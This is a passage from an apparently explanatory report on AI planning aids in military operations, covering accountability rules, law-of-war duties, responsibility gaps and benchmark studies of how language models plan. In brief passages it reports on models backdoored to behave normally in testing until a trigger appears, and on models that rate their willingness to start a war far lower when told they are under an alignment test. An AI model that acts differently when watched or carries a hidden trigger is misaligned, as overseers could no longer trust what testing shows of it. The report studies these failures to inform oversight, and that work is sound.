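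Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named, accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the military would have to keep readable records of the system's reasoning and review its legality. They had targeting in mind, and their wording would not cover the port plan because nobody proposed to use force.

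The directive reaches further where it reprints the department's AI ethics principles, which come from a separate 2020 memorandum. Under these principles, personnel exercise judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". This keeps responsibility with people but doesn't help anyone divide it between the planner, the staff lead and the commander.

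The directive may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the order's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what would protect testing and human judgement if the revision sped up fielding. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for a narrower revision. It is unclear whether the department met its deadline.

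A rewrite meant to speed up fielding seems unlikely to add duties for planning aids. However, CSIS proposes treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring projects such as Agent Network under the rules for weapon systems, at least for their targeting functions, but would not change how the port team's aid is treated.

Congress has considered writing some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need a way to intervene, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The House committee's version was sparser and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether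 the Senate text would pass. The Senate bill's most useful provision for planning staffs may be a repository of failures and near misses, if it accepts reports about planning aids. If the port team had discovered the missing hospital in a rehearsal, another team could have learned about the error from the repository.

### Training the people who approve

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, applies to military AI more broadly. It is not legally binding. Under one provision, states should train the personnel who use military AI or approve its use. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

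It matters that the declaration includes people who approve, because the commander at the port never touched the aid. But it does not specify what the training should contain or how to tell whether it worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more concrete about decision-support systems. It recommends that operators involved in lethal operations take qualifying examinations, that units be recertified regularly, and that each unit have a responsible-AI officer to document errors by both the software and its users. A list of the ways its own aid goes wrong would probably help a planning staff more than a general lecture on automation bias. A commander who knew that the aid reports an empty search as a fact would have had a specific reason to question the summary.

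Allies describe the human role in different terms. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, compares the American phrase about human judgement with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". It treats all three as versions of the same legal duties, but with different implications for procedures, training and records. It adds that, in practice, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool. A multinational staff that shares one country's planning tool could likewise end up working to that country's standard.

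### Precaution and command responsibility in the law of war

When officers call a commander responsible for a plan, they usually mean that the commander answers for it to higher headquarters. Command responsibility in the law of war is narrower. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by the people under them. Superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take the feasible measures within their power.

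The doctrine therefore applies only when a subordinate commits a breach. A planning aid is not a subordinate in this sense, and a planner who overlooks a hospital by honest mistake has not normally committed a war crime. The port commander might lose the post, but a prosecutor would have little basis for charges.

An article in The Cove illustrates the doctrine from a commander's position, using an example from targeting rather than planning. A commander has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's model, and cannot audit the model or the intelligence behind it. The article's suggestions include a short script for the legal officer, in which the first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. A planning staff has days rather than seconds, so it has less excuse for not asking the equivalent question.

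The duties of precaution in Article 57 apply more directly to planning because they bind those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. Nobody may launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The US has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, but an officer who relied on an AI aid when a phone call would have settled the question would struggle to argue that checking was not feasible.

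Cutting the port's own data line is not an attack, because it is not an act of violence against an adversary. During an armed conflict, the team would still have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but that duty is much less specific than the rules on attacks.

Legal duties are harder to determine for offensive cyber plans. If the team were instead planning to disable an enemy port's logistics server that a hospital also used, its duties would depend on whether the operation counted as an attack. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that lawyers disagree about whether loss of function without physical damage is enough to make an operation an attack, and whether data counts as an object. In the article's hypothetical, two states release the same self-directing malware against a common enemy, disabling military systems, and the effects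 spread to civilian ones. One state regards this as an attack and applies the full set of precautions, while the other regards it as an ordinary operation and does not. The second reading gives planners an incentive to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

According to the Lieber Institute, people generally stay in the loop during planning, but their oversight weakens as an operation moves through target selection, execution and monitoring. With malware that finds its own route, planning may therefore be the last stage at which anyone can take precautions. The plan would have to set the malware's limits, such as a list of networks to avoid, an expiry date and a way to stop the code. An AI planning aid could help by mapping which civilian services depend on a target. But if it left a hospital off the list, there might be no watch officer who could restore the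 hospital's connection.

### Too little blame or too much

Many officers would argue that the existing command rules are enough. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and commanders have always approved plans that rest on intelligence and engineering they cannot check themselves. The Lieber Institute article gives this view some legal support. It argues that the abstract wording of the law of war is a strength because it lets old rules govern new technology, and that many of the difficulties people attribute to AI come from vague terms such as "excessive" or from cyberspace itself.

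Critics can reply that relying on a model differs from relying on an analyst. The commander can question an analyst, knows something of the analyst's record, and can expect the analyst to care about being wrong. A language model will also answer questions, but CSET warns that such models can fabricate justifications. The command rule also identifies who must answer without showing that this person could have known better. Its defenders can fairly respond that the commander chose to rely on the aid and could have insisted on a human check. This response works well for the port plan, where the check was one telephone call, but less well when nobody on the staff could have done the check.

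In those cases there may be a responsibility gap. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, describe this as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control that leaves no person who can appropriately answer for what an AI system does. They draw on earlier philosophical work that distinguishes four forms. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain the decision to the people it affected. In a public accountability gap, no institution can explain it to the public. In an active responsibility gap, the people involved do not recognise their own duty to prevent the harm.

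The hospital case has no culpability gap, because the planner, the staff lead and the commander could each have arranged the telephone call. But if the team kept no record of the search, nobody could explain to the hospital or an inquiry why the plan left it out. Active responsibility had also failed well before the intruder arrived, since each person assumed looking for omissions was somebody else's job.

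The gap is more plausible when an aid ranks options by simulation. If a hidden assumption in the simulation makes disconnecting a hospital look almost harmless, the staff may have no realistic way to find it before the deadline. The commander then has control over the plan but lacks the understanding to use it. Mao and colleagues hold that at least one person must keep both. One reply is to hold responsible whoever allowed the staff to use a ranking that it could not check. That person made a real choice and can answer for it. But the person may have been a procurement official who made that choice years earlier, with only a general warning that such systems make mistakes. Holding that official responsible narrows the gap, but the official's responsibility is rather weak.

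Mao and colleagues propose looking for such gaps while the software is being designed, by comparing the system's planned functions with the role of each person around it. Developers then write requirements for who reviews, who can override and what the system records. In a user study, experts scored the resulting requirements higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial or military project.

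The opposite danger is that a person takes more blame than their control over events warrants. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technical system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light showed only that the system had sent a relief valve the signal to close. Operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The port team's aid made a similar substitution when it reported the result of a search as a fact about the network.

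At the port, investigators would probably question the watch officer first, because that officer cut the line, and then the planner, whose name is on the draft. Elish's argument does not make either of them blameless. A planner who signs an unread draft has done something wrong whatever the software did, and the prospect of blame gives the next planner a reason to read the draft. But if headquarters disciplines the planner and ends the inquiry there, the aid will write the same sentence for the next team.

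A single case can involve both too little blame and too much. The hospital's patients might find that no court will hold anyone liable, while a junior officer loses a career over a sentence that a developer could have fixed quickly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to name an accountable person faces the same difficulty. Naming someone settles who must answer, but it's fair only if that person can refuse the system's output, has time to examine it and can get information from the supplier. Without those powers, the accountable person would be a moral crumple zone. If the unit documents errors, as CSET recommends, investigators have at least some way to trace a mistake back to the supplier or developer.

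### Pairing people with particular systems

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026), Wood tries to prevent the gap by changing the human role. He proposes that people who work with opaque AI systems in war should act as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, and a dog may act against its handler's wishes. Armies trust dogs anyway because the handler has trained with the animal and can sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency.

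Handlers would join while the system was still in training. They would learn what data it used, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would judge whether conditions suited the system, and halt its use if they did not. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Because the handler decides when to "take off the leash", the handler bears responsibility for what the system does.

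This supplies some of what is missing according to the gap argument. A handler who had spent weeks trying to make the port team's aid fail would probably have discovered that it reports empty searches as facts, and could have deleted the sentence. The same person would then know the system and control its use.

Wood had combat systems in mind, though, and offers only a sketch of how the approach would work. It is harder to apply to planning. A handler who knew the aid but not the port would have known that the sentence was unreliable without knowing that the hospital was on the line. Planners also get slower feedback than dog handlers, who see a mistake at once. A planner may learn of one months later, or never if nobody carries out the plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough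 feedback to learn its patterns. Wood wants handlers to rely on well-honed "gut feelings" when time is short, but planning is a poor setting for developing them.

Access is another obstacle, because companies usually train the large models long before any planner sees them. Handlers would also have to start again after a change of supplier like the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and most of the agents on GenAI.mil could not have a dedicated handler. A unit could approximate the training phase by giving one planner a week and a set of old orders with known problems to try to make the aid fail, and by repeating this after every change of model. The Cove similarly suggests that lawyers review a decision-support system again whenever its developer updates or replaces the underlying model.

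Long use would also fail to reveal some faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that an adversary has tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but differently when a particular trigger appears. A handler who had worked with such a model for a year without trouble would trust it more than a newcomer would. Wood acknowledges that AI systems can fail in ways that dogs don't, such as through poisoned data, and that networked systems can spread one error across many platforms. He also worries about attachment, and cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. In a planning staff, attachment would more likely lead a handler to defend the aid's drafts against colleagues who doubt them.

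Making the handler responsible for all the aid's output would also bring back the moral crumple zone. If the handler is a sergeant and a colonel wants the plan by six o'clock, a formal right to withdraw the aid may be of little use. A narrower duty would be fairer. The handler could answer for whether the aid suits the task and for warning the staff about its usual mistakes. The staff lead could answer for deciding who checks what, and the commander for accepting whatever remains unchecked. Under this division, the handler at the port would have warned that the aid cannot establish that a service is absent, and the staff lead would have asked someone to call the internet provider.

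## How well language models plan without a human team

How much checking a planning aid needs depends on how good its uncorrected drafts are. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured this for mission analysis. It had twenty language models analyse ten invented crises without human help and graded the results against 1,257 items written by planning experts. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. Most of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice.

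### What MA-Bench asks of a model

Each crisis involves real countries and comes with ten to twelve documents, such as the order, intelligence reports, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model receives all the documents in one prompt and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words under twelve headings, from the higher commander's intent to the decisions the commander will face.

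In one scenario, the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, after Russia and China veto a United Nations force. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, in case the president later approves it. A good brief points out that the two tasks conflict, because visible planning for regime change would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

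The experts broke each scenario into yes-or-no items. About a third concern facts stated in a single document, another third require the model to combine several facts, and the rest are judgments the model must infer. The boundaries are not always clear. For example, the conflict between the two tasks in Cuba counts as an inferred judgment, although it is almost explicit in one of the documents.

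Most items are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The other 157 describe wrong moves, such as presenting an uncertain attribution as confirmed, and cost 5 or 9 points each. The score is:

(points for requirements met − points for wrong moves made) / points for all requirements

The table applies this to an invented brief for the port team.

| Item | Weight | What the brief does | Points |
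|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator may alter the crane controllers | 9 | States it | 9 |
| The isolation of the crane network is an assumption that someone must check | 9 | Omits it | 0 |
| The team needs permission to install sensors | 5 | States it | 5 |
| Cargo traffic peaks at the weekend | 2 | Omits it | 0 |
| Wrong move: treats an unconfirmed report of an intruder as fact | −5 | Makes it | −5 |

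The brief scores 9/25, or 0.36. Without the wrong move it would have scored 14/25, or 0.56. A perfect brief scores 1, and a brief with enough wrong moves can score below 0.

### What the models left out

Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest weighted score, 0.574, followed by Grok 4.6 at 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.514. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, 0.302. With only ten scenarios, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so the order of the top few models is unreliable.

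All the models did worse on requirements that took more judgment to meet. Across the sixteen main models (the other four were mostly smaller versions), briefs met 58.1 percent of the requirements that a single document could answer, 49.0 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33.4 percent of those that required inference. They met 72 percent of the requirements about what the force must or must not do, which an order usually states, but only 38 percent of those about upcoming decision points and 31 percent of those about what the commander needs to know before deciding.

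Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching for keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60 percent were outright omissions and fewer than 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. Another 28 percent did not fit any category, and the rest were incomplete or in the wrong place. The average brief failed 59 of its 110 requirements. That works out to roughly 36 omissions and one incorrect or unsupported statement, plus about four of the listed wrong moves.

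Reviewers can easily miss an omission in a model's plan. In the Cuban scenario, a table in the documents lists seven governments that had offered help, including two that were willing to take in refugees. Claude Opus 5's brief cites the paragraph containing the table three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". A reviewer who checked the citations would find them correct, even though the brief doesn't tell its reader which embassies to call.

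### What this means for a reviewer

A reviewer who checked every sentence of an average brief against its source might find about five of these problems, and perhaps a few more among the incomplete or unsorted failures. Such a reviewer could catch most false statements but would miss nearly all of the dozens of omissions, because there is no sentence to check. A staff that plants errors to test its reviewers should therefore plant omissions too.

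To find omissions, the planner can again write a list before reading the draft. A complete list would mean redoing the mission analysis, so it makes sense to concentrate on the headings where models do worst. At the port, the planner could list the decisions the commander will face and the information each one requires, and spend less time on the limits in the order. One of those decisions is whether to cut the link to the cranes, and working out what the commander must know first will soon lead the planner to ask what else connects to the crane network.

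Comparing several drafts may also help. Another of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Cuba named all seven governments, so a planner with both drafts would have noticed the difference. MA-Bench did not test this method, and comparing drafts can't reveal a judgment that is missing from all of them.

Models include some of the missing material when they are allowed to write more. Removing the word limit raised the average score by 0.098, and Claude Opus 5 went from 0.514 to 0.699, the highest score in the test. But the extra text gives people more to read, and GPT-6 Astra gained only 0.078 by writing about 7,100 words instead of 2,300. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made little difference across five models, changing scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowering them.

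Wrong moves need a different check. They were most common under the heading for known facts, where models made 44 percent of the mistakes the experts had listed. For each fact in that part of the brief, a reviewer can check whether the source confirms it or merely reports it.

### How far to trust the scores

The main weakness of MA-Bench is that no human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether 62 percent is a poor result. A 3,000-word brief has about 27 words for each of its 110 requirements, and a human team would probably leave out a good deal too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a brief takes a planning team a week or more, so they spent the experts' time on the grading items instead. Direct comparisons with people come from studies of cyber plans for the Locked Shields exercise and from the US Air Force's DASH experiments.

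The grader is itself a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. To test it, four qualified military planners independently graded the same 190 items. They split evenly on 26, and the model agreed with the majority on 78 percent of the other 164. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. It averaged 0.43 between pairs of planners and 0.40 between the model and each planner. So the model grades about as well as a fifth planner would, but both figures are modest, and experts often disagree about whether a brief has met a requirement.

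The grader did worst on wrong moves. In the comparison's 42 such items on which most planners agreed, the planners found the mistake in about 7 and the grader in about 19. Confusing wording may explain part of the gap, since a "pass" on these items means that the brief made the mistake. The researchers reworded some items before the main test, but the average of four wrong moves per brief may well still be too high.

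The number of false statements, however, may be too low. The grader is given the brief and the items but not the source documents, so it can catch an invented fact only if an item happens to cover it. The test also contains seven times as many requirements as wrong moves, so there are more chances to record an omission than an error. The test is good evidence that models leave out a great deal, but weaker evidence that what they do write is reliable.

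MA-Bench covers only one planning step and only US joint staff doctrine. It also tests models with a single prompt, so products that search the documents repeatedly and check their own drafts may do better. Others may do worse, because a supplier's safety filter can interrupt the work. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs mid-sentence without explanation, including all five on one of the crises.

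Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the US military. In 2025 the Pentagon chose the company to lead Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning. Scale AI could benefit from a result that makes language models look inadequate on their own, since it sells systems built around them. The researchers have published the documents, items, briefs and grades, so others can check the work. When they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the briefs again, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

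### Testing plans in a simulator

Once the staff moves on to courses of action, it can test a plan in simulation. The US Army Research Laboratory was early to combine simulation with a language model. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo with excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The model returned several courses of action within seconds. A person could choose one, ask for changes in plain language and approve the result, which then ran in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

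Goecks and Waytowich report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than the alternatives, which included an expert human and systems trained by trial and error. The scenario was an attack across a river with four bridges. The simulator awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each retreat or loss.

The experiment provides little evidence about human oversight, because the feedback was the same two instructions every time. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation units. Repeating the same feedback made the comparison fair, but it meant that nobody had to work out what was wrong with a plan. The model also received the enemy's positions as facts, and most of the enemy force only defended fixed points, which removed much of the difficulty of mission analysis.

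*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Zhengzhou University in China, divides the planning among several agents and makes the simulated enemy more intelligent. The task is to plan an air raid on a defended command centre. One agent proposes routes, another estimates each route's likely success and losses, and a third writes a timed plan for all the aircraft. An ordinary program then checks the plan against fixed rules and returns it for repair if it breaks one. In the simulator, a language model trained on earlier runs predicts where the attackers will go and directs the defences.

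Against a simple enemy without this prediction, the agents' plans succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for plans that one model wrote in a single step. The gain is 14 percentage points, or 19.4 percent in relative terms, which is the figure in the abstract. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Not every combination of agents did better than the single model, since the success rate was only 65 percent without the agent that proposes routes.

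The predicting enemy was harder to beat. Against it, the agents' plans succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next-best planner. The choice of enemy also changed how plans ranked. In a separate test of seven plans, the one that did best against the simple enemy, with 84 percent success, tied for last against the predicting enemy, with 53 percent. A commander therefore can't judge a plan by its success rate without knowing how the simulated enemy behaved.

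Huang and colleagues also ranked seven plans by having a language model read them, by having human experts read them, and by simulating them. The model ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in simulation, with severe losses. The researchers conclude that reading a plan can't replace simulating it. But the experts' ranking matched the simulation except that they swapped the top two plans, which is a good result for human review. Seven plans are too few to settle the matter, and the simulator is an imperfect standard because it is two-dimensional and each run covers at most 20 seconds of simulated time.

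Neither system shows how well a complete planning product works in a headquarters. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that covers the whole planning process, and notes that few evaluations of such systems are public because of security restrictions.

### When a language model is the referee

A simulator can calculate whether a missile hits an aircraft, but it can't easily calculate whether a port operator would agree to stop loading after a vague warning. In a wargame, a referee decides such questions, and a staff could give this job to a language model.

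In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how consistent a language model is as a referee. The test used 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. For each action, the model set a target for a die roll that decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein then kept the rolls fixed and had the same model judge the actions again. The outcome changed for 3 to 6 percent of actions when the model could only adjust a target from a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it set the target freely.

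The experiment used scripted actions and measured consistency rather than accuracy, but a staff can still use its findings. If the referee's rulings decide which of the port team's options wins, the staff should run the comparison several times and check how many rulings the winner depends on. Total scores can hide changes in individual rulings. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most reversals cancelled out.

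Matlin (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that a wargame that uses language models should not inform plans until someone has made an auditable case that it is safe. He would use such games to find faults in AI agents instead. One of his concerns is that the models' text determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. His rule is sensible for a game used to pick the winning plan, but it seems too strict for a planner who asks a model to play the intruder and suggest objections, since the planner can check each objection separately.

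### When a language model is a player

A model that plays the enemy can distort the comparison of plans if it is more or less aggressive than a real enemy would be. Most research on this concerns national leaders in a crisis. Their task differs from a planning staff's, but the studies show how much a model's choices depend on how people set up the game.

In the early study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had five models act as nations in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

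Tests of newer models have not settled how well they plan without a human team. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. Deadlines also changed how they played. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 percent of those with one.

In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the AI players showed more restraint at first. They avoided war over a disputed border, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say whether this objective or some other feature of the game led to the nuclear use. But the enemy in a staff wargame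 nearly always has an objective, so the planner should try more than one wording of it.

A model's answer can also change when the same question is repeated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers on escalation, far less often than Payne's results might suggest, but a single multiple-choice question puts less pressure on a model than a long game against an opponent. The study did not put the questions to human experts, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than people.

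Models may also behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked twenty recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate how willing they would be to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, and it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values.

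The sentence also changed which factor influenced the answers most. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties came first for 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. Chupilkin used a single, very direct sentence and a simplified decision, so the size of the effect may not carry over to planning. Still, a unit that tests a planning aid should use the prompts and documents it uses in its daily work, and leave out anything that identifies the exercise as a test.

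## Cyber defence plans by AI agents and by expert teams

MA-Bench did not establish how language models compare with human planners. Sarjakivi and Moilanen made that comparison for defensive cyber operations. They gave AI agents the same order that 17 national teams had received at Locked Shields 2025, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and compared the agents' plans with the teams' own choices. Experienced team leaders gave the best agent design 7 out of 10. The agents were fairly good at deciding what to defend but poor at deciding how many people it would take.

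### How the comparison worked

In the Locked Shields exercise, teams defend the networks of a fictional country for two days against attackers who play a hostile state. Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) describe the teams' work in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*. Each team secures more than 140 machines, including industrial control systems, then detects and reports attacks and restores what the attackers damage.

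The comparison covered two decisions: what to defend first, and how many people to assign to which jobs. Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen, in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Defensive Cyber Operations Decision-Making Model*, had asked 17 experts which decisions matter most, and nine named each of these. Nine also named how to respond to an attack, but that decision is mostly made once an attack is under way. Five of the experts thought Locked Shields reflected real operations poorly. One complaint was that teams work without the owners of the systems and may leave a whole region without electricity for long periods. The port team has no such freedom, so a plan that would do well at Locked Shields could fail at the port because nobody had consulted the operator.

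Sarjakivi and Moilanen tested five agent designs on three models. GPT-5 was the strongest commercial model they used. A unit can run the other two, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, on its own hardware without an internet connection. The researchers ran each combination of design and model three times and kept the most comprehensive and coherent plan from each, which left 15 plans.

Three experts scored each plan from 1 to 10. All three had led national teams at Locked Shields and written their teams' plans. They also answered yes (1), partially (0.5) or no (0) to whether the plan was executable, whether its priorities were reasonable and whether its staffing was reasonable. The teams' own plans were not available, so the researchers reconstructed the main decisions from after-action reports.

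### Why hand-picked context helped and wargaming did not

Each design kept the features of the one before it and added something. The port examples are invented.

| Design | What it added | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | A plain request | "Write a defence plan from this order" |
| Advanced prompt | Good prompting practice, such as a role, steps and an output format | The planner asks for a table of systems in order of priority |
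| Document search | A store of documents that the agent can search | The agent finds passages from the network inventory |
| Hand-picked context | Relevant material that a person puts directly into the agent's instructions | The planner pastes in the operator's full list of systems |
| Wargaming tool | A separate tool that criticises the draft, which the agent then revises | The tool predicts how an intruder would respond to the plan |

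The design with hand-picked context did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80 percent on whether the plan was executable. With GPT-5, it also scored 100 percent on priorities, meaning every rater answered yes. All the other agents either invented some of the capabilities to defend or listed them incompletely.

A search returns passages that resemble the question, so it can easily miss part of a list that is spread over several documents. Pasting in the list avoids this and keeps irrelevant text out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. But someone has to decide what is relevant, which is part of mission analysis. The best score was therefore achieved by a person and an agent working together, and it depends on the person's judgement about which documents are still accurate.

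The agent with the wargaming tool started from the plan that the hand-picked design had produced. It focused its revisions on technical details, some of them invented, and the revised plan no longer included the complete list of what to defend. Sarjakivi and Moilanen assume that too much context distracted the agent from the original task.

This is weak evidence against wargaming a plan, which human staffs do routinely, but a good reason to be careful with revisions. A planner who has approved one draft will naturally look at what the next draft adds and may not notice what it leaves out. A simple program could compare the systems listed in the two drafts and flag any that disappeared. The planner could also have the tool return only its objections, then decide which ones justify a change.

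Output formats can cause errors too. Sarjakivi and Moilanen recommend tables because they lead a model to complete every field, but they also found that agents invented content to fill the cells. A planner who asks for a table should therefore allow "unknown" as an entry.

### Too few people

The agents proposed teams that were on average 85 percent smaller than the real ones.

The after-action reports partly support the agents' use of small teams, because high-performing teams were 23 percent smaller than average. But for every 100 people on an average team, the high performers had 77 and the agents had 15, so the agents' teams were still about 80 percent smaller than the high performers'. The reports suggest that some teams had more people than they needed, but they don't show that 15 would have been enough. The high performers may also have managed with fewer people because theirs were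 more experienced.

The average isn't a correct answer either, because budgets and the supply of specialists affect how many people a country sends, and some countries may send more than the defence requires since the exercise is also training. The number of team members has grown more than tenfold in ten years, and Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models relied on old data. If so, a planner could correct much of the error by giving the agent recent team sizes.

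Fourteen of the agents' 15 team structures were flat, while over 81 percent of the real teams had several layers, with operations leaders between the commander and the squad leaders. Only a third of the agents' plans grouped people by the capability they defended or in a matrix, the most common approach among the real teams.

The headcount partly explains this, since a team of 15 hardly needs squad leaders. A planner who corrects only the headcount could end up with 77 people reporting to one commander. Settling the team's size first and then having the agent redraw the organisation is safer.

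### How far to trust the scores

The main weakness is that the experts scored only the agents' plans, so there are no scores for a human team's plan to compare them with. Sarjakivi and Moilanen also conclude that agents can significantly accelerate planning, but they report no timings for drafting or checking.

Keeping the best of three runs makes the agents look more reliable than they were, because results varied widely between runs. If, for example, a single run produces an acceptable plan 40 percent of the time, at least one of three runs will do so 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). A staff can use the same method, but someone has to read all three plans and recognise the best. A reader with less experience than Sarjakivi, who led the Finnish team that won Locked Shields in 2022, might choose the plan that reads most smoothly.

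The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. Teams wrote their after-action reports after they knew how the exercise had gone. Sarjakivi, Ihanus and Moilanen (*Using Wargaming to Model Cyber Defense Decision-Making*) note that operations of this kind rarely follow the planned path, so a report may describe an organisation that the team improvised. Nobody carried out the agents' plans, so experts can only give an opinion on whether they would have worked.

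With only three raters, one rater changing an answer from "partially" to "yes" moves a plan's score by about 17 percentage points. The raters mostly agreed, but all had led teams in this exercise and may share habits from it, including a preference for large teams. The agents were also at a disadvantage because the researchers did not tune the prompts to each model and the agents did not have the teams' standard procedures.

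All three models date from 2025. The findings on incomplete lists, invented assets, variation between runs and the failed wargaming revision may well not hold for newer models, because they depend largely on how well a model handles long documents. Hand-picked context might then matter less. But the newer models in MA-Bench still left out much of what experts wanted, so a planner shouldn't assume that a list is complete. A better model also can't compensate for missing information, such as how many analysts a country can spare.

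### Trials in US cyber units

Some units already use AI in this kind of planning. Hull (2026), in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, describes an exercise in which a real team, similar to the port team, defended systems for deployment planning, aviation, logistics and medical care. The soldiers used Gemini to structure planning problems, organise technical data and speed up work on risk management and mission defence plans. They reviewed and validated everything it produced.

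The article is the Army's own account and has no measurements. It confirms that a team used the tool for planning, but it leaves out how long the reviews took and what mistakes the soldiers found. With a log of the soldiers' corrections, the next team could have seen which parts of a draft need the most attention.

*Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow* (Weingartner, 2026) describes a more specialised prototype, Aegis-4, which Air Force Major Gabrielle Nesburg developed at Carnegie Mellon University. One agent describes the operating environment, and another writes intelligence requirements, which are the questions a commander needs answered before deciding. The other two match those questions to enemy behaviour and the data that would reveal it, and check whether sensors are in the right places to collect that data. Operators tried the system alongside manual planning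 at a US Cyber Command event, but Weingartner gives no scores. Scores would be useful because the models in MA-Bench were weak at working out what a commander needs to know.

### Response plans and approval rules

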